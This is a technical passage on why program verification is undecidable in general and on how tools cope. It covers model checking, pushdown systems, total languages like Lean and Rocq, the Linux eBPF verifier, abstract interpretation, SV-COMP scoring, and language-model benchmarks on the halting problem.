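The proof for the binary step limit is similar. A number with *n* binary digits is less than 2ⁿ, so simulation takes at most exponential time. To reduce any other problem in EXPTIME to this one, we set the limit to at least D's running time. Even a limit of 2^*p*(*n*) is short in binary, because it is a 1 followed by *p*(*n*) zeros.

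The last column depends on what mathematicians have proved about the classes. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems in EXPTIME are not in P. An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time procedure. No one has proved the same for PSPACE-complete problems. Most complexity theorists believe that P and PSPACE differ, which would follow if P and NP differ, because PSPACE contains NP. Both questions are open, so it is only a conjecture that deciding whether a program halts within a memory limit takes more than polynomial time.

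Ordinary programming constructs can produce the same difficulty without a Turing machine in sight. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes programs that have only true-or-false variables and function calls, with no loops or recursion. Here is a small example:

```
A()     = B(true) and B(false)
B(a)    = C(a, true) or C(a, false)
C(a, b) = (a != b)
```

A returns true exactly when, for every value of a, some value of b makes C true. A does return true here, because b can always be the opposite of a. Each further variable adds one line to the program but doubles the number of combinations of values, so 60 variables give 2⁶⁰ combinations. Deciding what programs of this kind return is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Allowing recursion can make the problem harder still. According to *Analysis of Boolean Programs*, deciding whether a program with true-or-false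 variables can reach a given point is PSPACE-complete without recursion and EXPTIME-complete with it.

These are worst-case results, so a procedure can still be fast on many programs. Engineers regularly verify finite systems with model checking, a systematic search through a system's states.

### Larger inputs and open systems

Programmers usually want a program to work for inputs of any size, on whatever computer it runs. If we showed by exhaustive search that a sorting program works on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, we would have to start again for a machine with 16. A proof that merge sort is correct covers lists of every length at once, and it is short because it leaves out memory size. A real computer can still run out of memory halfway through a sort, so programmers have to rule out that failure separately.

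Questions about what a program does on inputs of every size can be undecidable, even if its memory is only proportional to the length of its input. As we saw in the last section, we can determine what such a program does on any one input, but no procedure can always decide whether there is an input that makes it crash.

In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that the machines in his theoretical arguments had to have infinite memory, but that one could regard computers such as the ACE, which he had designed, as practical versions of them.

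Most computers also receive input from outside while they run. Suppose our three-bit machine adds a number that arrives over a network instead of always adding 2. It might go from 001 to 011 and back to 001, but this no longer shows that it will run forever. If the next number is 7, the machine reaches 000 and halts. We can still decide whether *some* sequence of messages would make it halt by searching the eight states it could reach, but whether it will actually halt depends on what the other computers send.

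A networked program can also store data elsewhere and read it back, so its own memory does not limit what it can compute. A finite control connected to storage that can always be extended is a Turing machine. Any actual network is finite too, but its storage can grow while the program runs, so we cannot determine the *n* in the 2ⁿ argument from the program's text and the size of one computer.

### Do most programs have an easy answer?

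No procedure decides halting for every program, but in one common model, a procedure can decide it for almost all programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) proved this in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* for Turing machines with *n* states, two symbols and a tape that has a left end but extends forever to the right. The head starts on the leftmost square of a blank tape. If it moves left from there, it falls off and the computation ends without counting as halted.

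Their procedure simulates the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to an internal state it has been in before, which takes at most *n* steps. If the machine halts or falls off, the procedure gives the right answer. If a state recurs first, the procedure gives no answer, because the tape may have changed and the machine may do something new. *As n grows, the share of n-state machines for which the procedure gives an answer approaches 100%.*

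To see why, suppose we choose a machine's rules at random. When the machine enters a state for the first time, it uses a rule it has not used before, which is equally likely to move the head left or right. Until a state recurs, the head therefore moves as if by coin toss. It falls off the tape on the first step with probability 1/2, on the third with probability 1/8 (right, left, left), and on the fifth with probability 1/16, apart from a small chance that the machine halts or repeats a state first. George Pólya's work on random walks implies that a head moving by coin toss eventually falls off with probability 1. If the machine has enough states, its head will probably fall off before any state recurs.

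The share approaches 100% slowly. We calculate that the procedure still fails on about a fifth of 100-state machines, and that the failure rate falls to 1% only at tens of millions of states.

We also learn little about useful programs from the result, because the typical machine in this model falls off its tape before doing anything interesting. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that the same test answers other undecidable questions for almost all machines, such as whether a machine halts on only finitely many inputs. A machine that falls off has read only a few squares, so it also falls off on every longer input that begins the same way.

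If the tape extends in both directions, the head cannot fall off, and the proof fails. For such machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov could settle the halting question only for a smaller share, the roughly 13.5% of large machines that never halt because they have no rule leading to the halting state. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) and Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen's *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) both left open whether the stronger result holds for two-way tapes.

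*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) calls results like the one for one-way tapes "an anomaly stealing the result". Programming languages have similar anomalies. For example, almost every long string of random characters fails to compile as C++. If we count such strings as programs that never halt, a procedure that only checks whether the text compiles is right about halting almost every time.

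Later researchers therefore looked for settings in which trivial programs do not dominate. Bienvenu and colleagues considered programming languages into which we can translate programs from any other language while adding at most a fixed number of symbols. In these languages, every procedure gives a wrong answer or no answer for a share of programs that stays above some positive number as programs get longer, even if the procedure can toss coins. The share of programs that halt also does not converge to a limit.

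Valmari proved a similar result for C++ programs without comments, paired with input files of any length and run with unlimited memory. For every checker that always answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and is never wrong, the share of pairs that get "I don't know" stays above some positive number. One way to prove that a checker keeps failing is to construct a program P for which it answers "I don't know" on every input of certain lengths. Each extra byte of input multiplies the number of possible inputs, and therefore the number of pairs that contain P, by 256. The total number of program-input pairs grows by about the same factor, so the pairs that contain P keep a roughly constant share of the total.

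That share can be extremely small. If P is 1,000 bytes long, the minimum failure rate the proof guarantees is less than 10⁻²⁴¹⁰. So neither Valmari's result nor Hamkins and Miasnikov's shows how common hard cases are in practice.

People usually write a program with some reason to expect that it will stop, so we have to test checkers on programs that people have written, not on random ones. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools, asking whether each program halts on all inputs. About two-thirds do. A correct "halts" earned 2 points, and a wrong "halts" lost 32. The researchers ran each model 20 times per program, picked ten of its answers at random, and counted any disagreement among the ten as "unknown". GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored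 3,448, behind only PROTON, the tool that had won the competition.

GPT-5's selected answers disagreed on only 3% of the programs. But when it correctly answered that a program could run forever, a separate checking tool accepted its evidence only 41% of the time. The models also did worse on longer programs. The competition includes both artificial test cases and real code, so we can't use these scores to estimate how often the models would fail on software in general.

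## Can verification be made decidable by restricting the programs?

Verification can become decidable if we restrict what programs can do. Limiting their memory to a fixed number of states is enough, even if we add one unlimited stack. If we instead admit only programs that always halt, termination is no longer in question, but questions about what a program returns on every input can still be undecidable.

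### Searching a finite model

Suppose that two processes, A and B, share a printer and must never use it at the same time. A shared variable, `lock`, is 0 when the printer is free. Each process repeats three steps:

```
T  wait until lock = 0
S  lock := 1
U  use the printer, then set lock := 0
```

We can write a state of the system as A's current step, B's current step and the value of `lock`. The system starts in TT0, and an error occurs if both processes reach U. Either process may take the next step, so a model checker follows both possibilities from every state.

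| Steps taken | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | TT0 |
| 1 | ST0, TS0 |
| 2 | UT1, SS0, TU1 |
| 3 | US1, SU1 |
| 4 | UU1 (error) |

One path to the error is TT0 ⇒ ST0 ⇒ SS0 ⇒ US1 ⇒ UU1. Both processes check that the printer is free before either takes the lock. A test would reveal this error only if the timing was right, but the search always finds it and gives the programmer the path that leads to it.

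Most processors have an instruction that tests a variable and sets it in a single step. If the processes use it, they go straight from T to U, and the only reachable states are TT0, UT1 and TU1. The search ends without finding an error, which proves that the processes never use the printer at the same time, however long they run.

Model checkers can also check properties of runs that never end. For example, the corrected system can repeat the loop TT0 ⇒ UT1 ⇒ TT0 forever, so B may never get the printer. In a finite system, a process can wait forever only if some loop like this exists, and a search can find every loop.

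The drawback is that the number of states multiplies with each added variable or process. The programmer also has to describe the program's data using finitely many values, and a mistake in that description can make the result wrong for the real program.

### Recursive programs

A recursive procedure can have any number of unfinished calls, so it may have infinitely many configurations even if its variables can only be 0 or 1. A search through them may never end. *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (Carayol and Hague, 2014) describes a method that always ends. It treats the program as a pushdown system, which is a pushdown automaton that reads no input. The control state records the global variables, and the stack records the local variables and unfinished calls.

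In the following program, `choose()` may return either true or false.

```
main():
    g := 0
    f()
    if g = 1: error

f():
    if choose():
        f()
        g := 1 - g
```

We write a configuration as the value of g followed by the stack, with the top of the stack first. F stands for a call to `f` that is about to start, R for a call that will flip g once the inner call returns, and M for `main` waiting for its call to return. The program starts `f` in the configuration 0FM, and the error occurs in 1M. Its rules are:

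| Rules | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0F → 0FR and 1F → 1FR | `f` calls itself |
| 0F → 0 and 1F → 1 | `f` returns immediately |
| 0R → 1 and 1R → 0 | `f` flips g and returns |

The saturation algorithm builds a finite automaton that accepts exactly the configurations from which the program can reach the error. The automaton has the states 0, 1 and "end". It starts in the state that matches g and reads the stack from the top. At first it has a single arrow, 1 –M→ end, so it accepts only 1M. The algorithm then keeps applying one instruction: *if the program has a rule pX → qw, and the automaton can go from q to s by reading w, add an arrow from p to s labeled X.*

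1. The rule 0F → 0 leaves nothing to read, so the automaton stays in 0, and we add 0 –F→ 0. The other rules that shorten the stack give 1 –F→ 1, 0 –R→ 1 and 1 –R→ 0.
2. For the rule 0F → 0FR, the automaton can read FR by going from 0 to 0 and then to 1, so we add 0 –F→ 1. The rule 1F → 1FR similarly gives 1 –F→ 0.
3. Every rule now gives only arrows that we already have, so we stop.

The automaton accepts 0FM by going from 0 to 1 on F and from 1 to "end" on M. The program can therefore reach the error, for example by the run 0FM ⇒ 0FRM ⇒ 0RM ⇒ 1M.

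Suppose that `f` also flips g just before it calls itself. The first pair of rules becomes 0F → 1FR and 1F → 0FR. Step 1 gives the same arrows as before, but step 2 adds nothing, because reading FR from 1 leads back to 0, and 0 –F→ 0 already exists. The automaton's five arrows cover infinitely many configurations. From 0, it can read F only by staying in 0, which has no arrow for M. It therefore rejects 0FM, so the program never reaches the error, no matter how many times `f` calls itself.

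The algorithm always stops because there are finitely many possible arrows. In this example, new arrows start at 0 or 1, carry one of three labels and lead to one of three states, so there can be at most 18.

To see that the automaton accepts every configuration that can reach the error, suppose the program can go from one configuration to another in a single step, and the automaton accepts the second. The step replaces the top symbol X with some string *w*. After reading *w*, the automaton is in some state *s*, and the algorithm has added an arrow for X that also leads to *s*. The automaton therefore accepts the first configuration too. We can repeat this argument backward from the error, one step at a time.

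The automaton also accepts nothing else, because each arrow corresponds to a real run. For example, 0 –F→ 1 means that `f` can return with g = 1 if it starts with g = 0.

Richard Büchi first proved that the stacks a pushdown system can reach form a regular language, but his procedure took exponential time. According to Carayol and Hague, Didier Caucal found the first polynomial-time algorithm. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the pushdown system, which can be exponential in the length of the program.

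### Two threads or two counters

This method cannot handle programs with two threads that each have their own stack. Ramalingam (2000), in *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable*, proved that no analysis of such programs can be exact about both procedure calls and synchronization, even for the simplest questions. Kahlon, Ivančić and Gupta note that model checking a single pushdown system, by contrast, is efficient even for very expressive properties.

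We can prove that reachability is undecidable from the fact that no procedure decides whether two pushdown automata accept a common string. Given two automata, we write a thread for each. One thread chooses a letter, puts it in a shared variable and waits until the other has read it. Each thread then makes its automaton's move for that letter, and they repeat this until they choose to stop. They can both stop in accepting states exactly when the automata accept a common string, so a procedure that decided whether two threads can reach a given pair of states would also decide whether two automata accept a common string.

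An analysis can avoid this limit by ignoring synchronization and assuming that the threads' steps may occur in any order, or by ignoring which call each return belongs to. Either choice adds runs that the program cannot perform, so the analysis may report errors that never occur. Reachability is also decidable for some restricted kinds of synchronization, such as when two threads communicate only through locks and always release the most recently acquired lock first.

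Numbers of unlimited size cause the same problem. A counter machine is a program whose only data are a fixed number of non-negative integers, called counters. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, and check whether it is 0. A machine with one counter is a pushdown system, because a counter works like a stack of identical symbols. Marvin Minsky proved that machines with two counters can simulate every Turing machine.

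The simulation begins with two stacks that hold the tape on either side of the head, as in the proof about coroutines. If the tape contains only 0s and 1s, each stack is a binary number whose last digit is the top. Adding a digit to the stack doubles the number and adds the digit, and removing one halves the number and leaves the digit as a remainder. The machine uses a third counter for this arithmetic. To double a number, for example, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from the number and adds 2 to the third counter.

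We can then store three counters *a*, *b* and *c* as the single number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ. If *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this number is 12. Adding 1 to *b* triples the number to 36, while subtracting 1 from *a* instead halves it to 6. The machine tests whether *a* is 0 by checking whether the number is odd. It needs only one more counter to do these multiplications and divisions, so two counters are enough. The numbers quickly become enormous, but this affects only the speed of the simulation. Therefore, no procedure can decide, for every program with two unlimited counters, whether it ever reaches a given line.

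### Languages in which every program halts

A total language is a programming language in which every program halts on every input. Its designers choose rules that a compiler can check and that exclude every program that could run forever. These rules inevitably exclude some programs that always halt, because accepting exactly the programs that always halt would require deciding an undecidable question.

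The proof checkers Lean and Rocq contain such languages. Every function in them must halt because an endless computation could otherwise serve as a proof of anything. Lean's language reference gives the example of a circular proof that a proposition is true because it is true.

Both systems accept a recursive function if each call passes on a smaller part of some argument. Rocq's manual illustrates this with addition:

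```
add(0, m)     = m
add(p + 1, m) = add(p, m) + 1
```

The first argument drops by 1 with every call, so it eventually reaches 0. The manual also defines addition by recursion on the second argument, but names the first as the one that decreases. Rocq rejects this definition, even though the function halts, and accepts it once the programmer names the second argument.

Small changes in how a function is written can determine whether Lean accepts it. Lean accepts a function that counts down from *n* if the function splits *n* into the cases 0 and *n*′ + 1. It rejects a version that tests whether *n* equals 0 with the operator `==` and then subtracts 1, because it cannot prove automatically that *n* − 1 is smaller than *n*. If the test uses `=` instead, Lean finds a proof and accepts the function.

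Many useful functions do not call themselves on a smaller part of an argument. For these, the programmer usually shows that the arguments decrease under an ordering in which nothing can decrease forever, as Pennings (2025) describes in *Well-founded recursion in Rocq*. This works like the decreasing quantity in a proof of total correctness. For example, a function that searches a list from left to right can use the number of items left to search.

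Lean also has ways around the requirement. A function marked "partial" runs normally even if it may never halt. To keep its logic consistent, Lean does not let proofs use the function's definition, so one can prove very little about its results.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux's eBPF feature lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network packets or recording system calls. The kernel runs these programs in the middle of time-sensitive work, so an endless loop could freeze the computer. A verifier therefore has to establish that each program halts and uses memory safely before accepting it.

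The verifier originally allowed no loops, according to *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* (Alden, 2025). It now accepts many loops, but usually has to follow them one iteration at a time. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier examines at most 1 million instructions, and the only way to find out whether it will accept a program is to try loading it. Two nested loops of 1,000 iterations each exceed this limit if the verifier follows every iteration.

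*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presents a way to analyze many loop iterations at once. If a counter runs from 0 to 999, the verifier can analyze the loop for that whole range in two visits instead of 1,000. In tests on 6,705 programs, this more than halved the work for 89 of the 382 complex programs, but it also made the verifier reject 38 programs it had previously accepted.

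The verifier may also reject a program because of code that never runs. It keeps several records of the values each variable could have, including a range and a list of known bits. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which the range is 0 to 15 but the bits show that the value is exactly 15. The program then has a branch for values of at most 10, which can never run. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed this branch and computed a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. It then treated the value as completely unknown, which could make safe code look unsafe. Problems of this kind once led the verifier to reject valid networking programs and disconnected an entire cluster of servers. Vishwanathan and colleagues developed a quick test of whether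 the records have any value in common, which lets the verifier skip impossible branches.

Some projects let programmers supply a proof of safety that the verifier could not find on its own. The kernel then only has to check the proof, which has let it accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject. However, the proof checker must be correct. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 bugs in the existing checker, some of which could let unsafe programs through.

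Another option is to force a loop to halt instead of proving that it will. A 2025 Linux kernel change, *Add verifier support for timed may_goto*, lets programmers add an instruction that ends a loop after about a quarter of a second. The verifier can then accept the loop without knowing whether it would have ended by itself. The instruction checks the clock only once every 65,535 times it runs, so a loop with slow iterations can overrun the limit.

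A program that is guaranteed to halt may still take a long time to do so. Raj notes in *Fast-Path approach for BPF program Termination* that programs accepted by the verifier can run long enough to slow down the system. Alden explains that stopping one from outside is difficult because it may be holding locks that other parts of the kernel need.

Even with these restrictions, eBPF can run large programs. *DOOM in the kernel, or fibers in eBPF* (ayles, 2026) describes a compiler that turns the video game DOOM into a form that an unmodified verifier accepts. Each call to the eBPF program computes one step of the game, draws the picture and halts. A program outside the kernel keeps calling the eBPF program, so the game can go on indefinitely.

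### What remains undecidable when every program halts

In a total language, we can decide whether a program returns 0 on input 0 by running it. This is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem does not hold for total languages. Its proof relies on a program that runs forever, which a total language does not contain. We can also decide any other property that depends on a fixed, finite set of inputs by running the program on those inputs.

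Whether a program returns 0 on *every* input is still undecidable. Take any machine M and input x, and consider this program:

```
z(n):
    run M on x for n steps
    if M has halted by then:
        return 1
    else:
        return 0
```

This program always halts, because it simulates only *n* steps. It returns 0 on every input exactly when M runs forever on x, so a procedure that decided this property for all programs in the language would decide the halting problem. It is also undecidable whether two programs in the language compute the same function, since we could otherwise compare z with a program that always returns 0.

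Total languages make correctness less undecidable. Every program in a total language halts, so total correctness is the same as partial correctness, which is in Π₁ when the specification is checkable.

In the last part of the 1953 paper, Rice considered functions that always halt. Rice's Theorem 8 states that, given such a function, no procedure can decide whether the set of values it produces belongs to a given class, unless the class is trivial. This is consistent with our example about input 0, because the theorem concerns only the set of values and not which input gives which value. The functions that produce 0, 1, 2, 3, … and 1, 0, 2, 3, … have the same set of values, but only the first returns 0 on input 0. Whether a function returns 0 on *some* input depends only on its set of values, so it is undecidable.

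The proof depends on Theorem 7, which turns a function that may run forever on some inputs into one that always halts and produces the same set of values. Suppose a function *h* produces at least one value. We run *h* on all inputs in alternation until we find a value *v*. The new function treats its input as a code for two numbers, *i* and *t*. If *h* halts on *i* within *t* steps, the new function returns *h*(*i*), and otherwise it returns *v*.

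Suppose a procedure could decide whether an always-halting function produces a set in a given class. We could then semi-decide both the class and its complement, leaving aside the empty set, by first converting each function in this way. As in the proof of Rice's original theorem, both would have to contain the set of all non-negative integers, which is impossible.

The empty set needs separate treatment because a function that always halts produces at least one value. For such functions, the class containing only the empty set is easy to decide, since the answer is always no. Rice overlooks this case and the complementary one in stating Theorem 8.

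Rice adds that restricting the programs further, to those that compute primitive recursive functions, does not help. These are the functions we can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. J. Barkley Rosser had shown how to convert any function computed by an always-halting program into a primitive recursive one with the same set of values, so the theorem also holds for primitive recursive functions.

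### Functions that a total language leaves out

No computable list of deciders covers every decidable language, so every total language must leave out some computable functions. *One of them is its own interpreter.* Suppose that a total language contained a function `eval(p, x)` that returns the result of running any of the language's programs p on input x. We could then define another program:

```
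d(p) = eval(p, p) + 1
```

Running d on its own text gives d(d) = d(d) + 1, which no number satisfies. This contradiction doesn't arise in Python because the corresponding program never halts when given its own text. A Python program can also interpret the total language, so the missing function is computable.

Total languages leave out some functions that grow too fast. Languages whose loops all fix their number of repetitions in advance cannot compute the following function, a simplified version of one that Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1928:

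- A(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
- A(*m* + 1, 0) = A(*m*, 1)
- A(*m* + 1, *n* + 1) = A(*m*, A(*m* + 1, *n*))

For the Ackermann function A, A(3, 3) is only 61, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. Lean and Rocq can define this function because every recursive call either lowers the first argument or leaves it unchanged and lowers the second.

We can also construct a function that grows too fast to be defined in Lean. On input *n*, it takes every text of at most *n* characters that Lean accepts as a function from numbers to numbers, except those marked as partial or unsafe. It runs each of these functions on the inputs 0 to *n* and returns the largest result plus 1. If every such function halts, this one is computable. But it exceeds any such function with a definition of *c* characters on every input from *c* upward, so it has no such definition in Lean.

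A total language may also exclude the most natural program for a function because nobody has proved that the program halts. For example, a Lean function that counts the steps of the Collatz process from any starting number would require a proof of the Collatz conjecture before Lean accepted it.

Programmers can often work around these gaps with a step limit. A total language can contain an interpreter that runs a program for *n* steps and returns either its result or "unfinished". It can also describe another language's programs as data and define what they do, even if some never halt. *Library Cpdt.GeneralRec*, a chapter from a textbook on Coq, explains that this lets us reason in a total language about programs that could not run in it.

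## How do tools verify programs in unrestricted languages?

Programmers write most software in languages such as C and Python, which allow unlimited loops and recursion. No tool can halt on every program in such a language and correctly answer whether the program meets its specification. A tool that always answers yes or no is therefore wrong about some programs. Designers can choose which kind of mistake their tool makes, or let it leave difficult cases undecided.

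A sound verifier never approves an incorrect program, and a complete verifier approves every correct one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. As we saw for sorting, no verifier can be both sound and complete, even if it is allowed to run forever on some programs.

The main methods fail in different ways.

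| Method | What happens when it fails on a program |
|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | It reports an error that cannot occur |
| Bounded model checking | It misses an error that takes too many steps to appear |
| Automatic termination proof | It answers "unknown" or keeps searching |
| Proof assistant | It needs a proof from a person or another program |

### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977, in which an analyzer runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Each description must include every value that could occur. The simplest useful descriptions are intervals, such as "x is between 0 and 10". The Linux eBPF verifier also tracks intervals.

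In the following program, `table` has 1,001 entries, numbered from 0 to 1,000. We want to know whether lines 6 and 7 always write inside it.

```
1  x := 0
2  y := 0
3  while x < 1000:
4      x := x + 1
5      y := y + 1
6  table[x] := 1
7  table[y] := 1
```

The program returns to line 3 after every pass through the loop, so the analyzer collects the values that x and y can have there. Both start at 0. After one pass they may also be 1, after two passes 2, and so on. Adding one value at a time would take 1,000 rounds here, and for some loops it would never end. The analyzer therefore uses *widening*, which replaces an upper bound with infinity if it has grown.

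| Step | x at line 3 | y at line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Widening | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ |
| Checking another pass | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to ∞ |

For the last row, the analyzer computes what another pass does to the widened intervals. A pass begins only if x is below 1,000, so x is between 1 and 1,000 afterward. Including the starting value 0 gives 0 to 1,000. No test limits y, so its interval stays the same. Both results lie within the widened intervals, so those intervals cover any number of passes. The analyzer can safely replace them with the narrower ones in the last row.

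The loop ends only when x is at least 1,000, so x is exactly 1,000 on line 6, and the write is safe. For line 7, the analyzer infers only that y is not negative, so it warns that the program may write outside the table. This is a false alarm, because x and y are always equal.

The analysis always ends, because each variable has only two bounds and widening can push each bound to infinity only once. But widening loses information, and intervals cannot express how two variables are related. An analyzer that also tracks x − y would find that this difference is 0 before the loop and stays 0 on every pass, so y is 1,000 as well. Tracking differences takes more time and memory, and other programs would still cause false alarms. No improvement can remove every false alarm, because a sound verifier that always answers must reject some correct programs.

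Developers can still choose descriptions that suit a particular kind of program. The Cousots and their colleagues built the analyzer Astrée for control software. In 2003 it proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the Airbus A340 were free of run-time errors such as division by zero.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker examines every run up to a fixed length. If it describes the program accurately, every error it reports is real, but it can miss errors that appear later. Consider this program:

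```
1  x := input        (a whole number from 0 to 9)
2  while x < 1000:
3      x := 2*x + 1
4      if x = 47: crash
```

To check the first two passes, the tool writes out the loop body twice and gives x a new name after each assignment. It then asks whether any numbers satisfy all of these conditions:

- 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 9
- x₁ = 2x₀ + 1
- x₂ = 2x₁ + 1
- x₁ = 47 or x₂ = 47

A separate program called a solver looks for such numbers and finds none, because x₁ = 47 would require x₀ = 23, and x₂ = 47 would require x₀ = 11. With a third pass, the solver finds that x₃ = 8x₀ + 7 equals 47 when x₀ = 5. The tool reports the input 5, and the programmer can follow the run 5, 11, 23, 47.

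If the variables have a fixed number of bits, as they do in C, there are finitely many combinations of values, so the solver can always find the answer in principle, though it may take a very long time. Good solvers skip most combinations by working out which choices force others, much as we did when we traced 47 back to 23 and 11.

Suppose we change line 4 so that the program crashes when x is 48. The solver now finds no error, however many passes we include. To turn this into a proof, the tool can use the solver to check whether any run reaches an eleventh pass. None does, because x reaches 1,023 after ten passes when it starts from 0, and it grows faster from any other input. Ten copies of the loop body therefore cover every run.

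If line 2 were `while true` and x could grow without limit, no number of copies would cover every run. As with testing, no computable rule gives a sufficient bound for every program. The tool can instead try *k*-induction, which requires proving that the first *k* passes are safe and that any *k* safe passes in a row lead to another safe one. For our program, *k* = 1 is enough, because 2x + 1 is always odd and so never 48.

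### Ranking functions

The remainder r in the division program is a ranking function, a quantity that falls by at least 1 on every pass and is never negative while the loop runs. Termination provers search for such functions automatically.

```
while x < y:
    x := x + 2
    y := y + 1
```

Both variables increase here, so neither works alone as a ranking function. A tool can try functions of the form *a*x + *b*y + *c* and look for suitable *a*, *b* and *c*. Each pass changes the function by 2*a* + *b*, which must be at most −1. The function must also stay non-negative whenever *x* < *y*. Adding the same amount, positive or negative, to both variables doesn't affect whether *x* < *y*, but it would make the function negative for some values unless *a* + *b* = 0. So *a* = −*b*, the change on each pass is −*b*, and *b* = 1 works. With *c* = 0, the ranking function is *y* − *x*.

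For loops this simple, an algorithm can always determine whether a linear ranking function exists. However, some loops that halt have none:

```
while x > 0:
    x := x + y
    y := y - 1
```

This loop always ends, because y eventually becomes negative and x then falls until it is no longer positive. Each pass changes *a*x + *b*y + *c* by *a*y − *b*. This change is at most −1 for every y only if *a* = 0 and *b* is at least 1, but then the function is negative when y is low enough, so a tool that tries only linear functions has to answer "unknown". A more powerful tool can use two phases, one in which y falls below 0 and another in which x falls.

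Failing to find a ranking function is not evidence that a program runs forever. To prove non-termination, a tool can look for a set of states that the program reaches and never leaves, as the busy beaver researchers did.

### The software verification competition

SV-COMP is an annual competition for automatic verifiers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest one, which ran 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. Each task pairs a program with one of six properties, such as "always terminates" or "never accesses memory incorrectly". A verifier has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory for each task, so one that would run forever is stopped and the task is left unsolved.

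| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly reports that the property holds | +2 |
| Correctly reports a violation | +1 |
| Gives no answer | 0 |
| Reports a violation that does not exist | −16 |
| Approves a program that violates the property | −32 |

This scoring system favors cautious verifiers. If a verifier approves a program and is right with probability *p*, it gains 2*p* points and loses 32(1 − *p*) on average, so answering raises its expected score only if *p* is above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for reporting a violation is the same.

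For many tasks, a verifier also has to supply a witness, which is evidence that another program can check. The witness for a violation describes a run that leads to the error, and the witness for a correct program may contain loop invariants. When a witness is required, a correct answer earns points only if a checker confirms the witness. In 2026 the organizers cut the time for checking a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem is to solve.

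SV-COMP (2026) ranks the tools CPAchecker first, ESBMC-kind second and Symbiotic third at determining whether a program can reach an error. For memory safety, it ranks Symbiotic first, CPAchecker second and UAutomizer third.

Sultan and colleagues tested language models on SV-COMP's 2025 termination tasks. Some models scored much higher when the researchers counted any disagreement among ten answers as "unknown" instead of using one answer per program. The score of GPT-4o, an older model, rose from −5,145 to 546, and that of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, rose from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5 gained the least, because its answers rarely disagreed. Most of GPT-5's errors were on programs with several threads, and it made almost none on ordinary loops and recursion.

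The researchers also asked models for a formula describing exactly which inputs make a program run forever, and used a solver to compare each formula with a human-written one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 87% of first attempts for 40 short programs with simple conditions, and on 77% for 40 others whose conditions involved products or squares. Some of the wrong formulas were incomplete but still identified real cases of non-termination. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

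### Proof assistants

With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or a program writes a proof, and a small piece of software called the kernel checks every step. Finding the proof may take years or fail, but checking it always ends. An error elsewhere in the proof assistant can prevent someone from proving a true theorem, but it can't make the kernel accept a false one.

An error in the kernel could cause it to accept an invalid proof. One safeguard is to check the same proof with several kernels. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind the language, programmers have written independent kernels in Rust and in Lean itself, in addition to the original one in C++.

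Some tools combine automatic and human work. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier passes most of the reasoning to a solver. When the solver fails, the programmer adds a loop invariant or a "decreases" clause, which states a ranking function. The Dafny paper *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most developers have never learned to write these annotations, and describes a tool that uses language models to suggest them. A bad suggestion cannot make Dafny approve an incorrect program, because the verifier checks every annotation.

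Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same argument about full proofs. It does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Proof writing is therefore an unusually safe task for an unreliable system.

### The cost of a proof

The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core, shows how much work such proofs used to take. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), it became the first verified general-purpose kernel in 2009. The researchers proved functional correctness, which means that the C code can do only what a more abstract specification of the kernel allows. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

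seL4's developers have since extended its proofs to the compiled program, so users do not have to trust the compiler. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces a proof that, on 64-bit Arm processors, the kernel stops applications from learning information without authorization. All these results depend on published assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly.

In 2026 language models began to write proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a small test program that passes them to a library, and checks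 for crashes.

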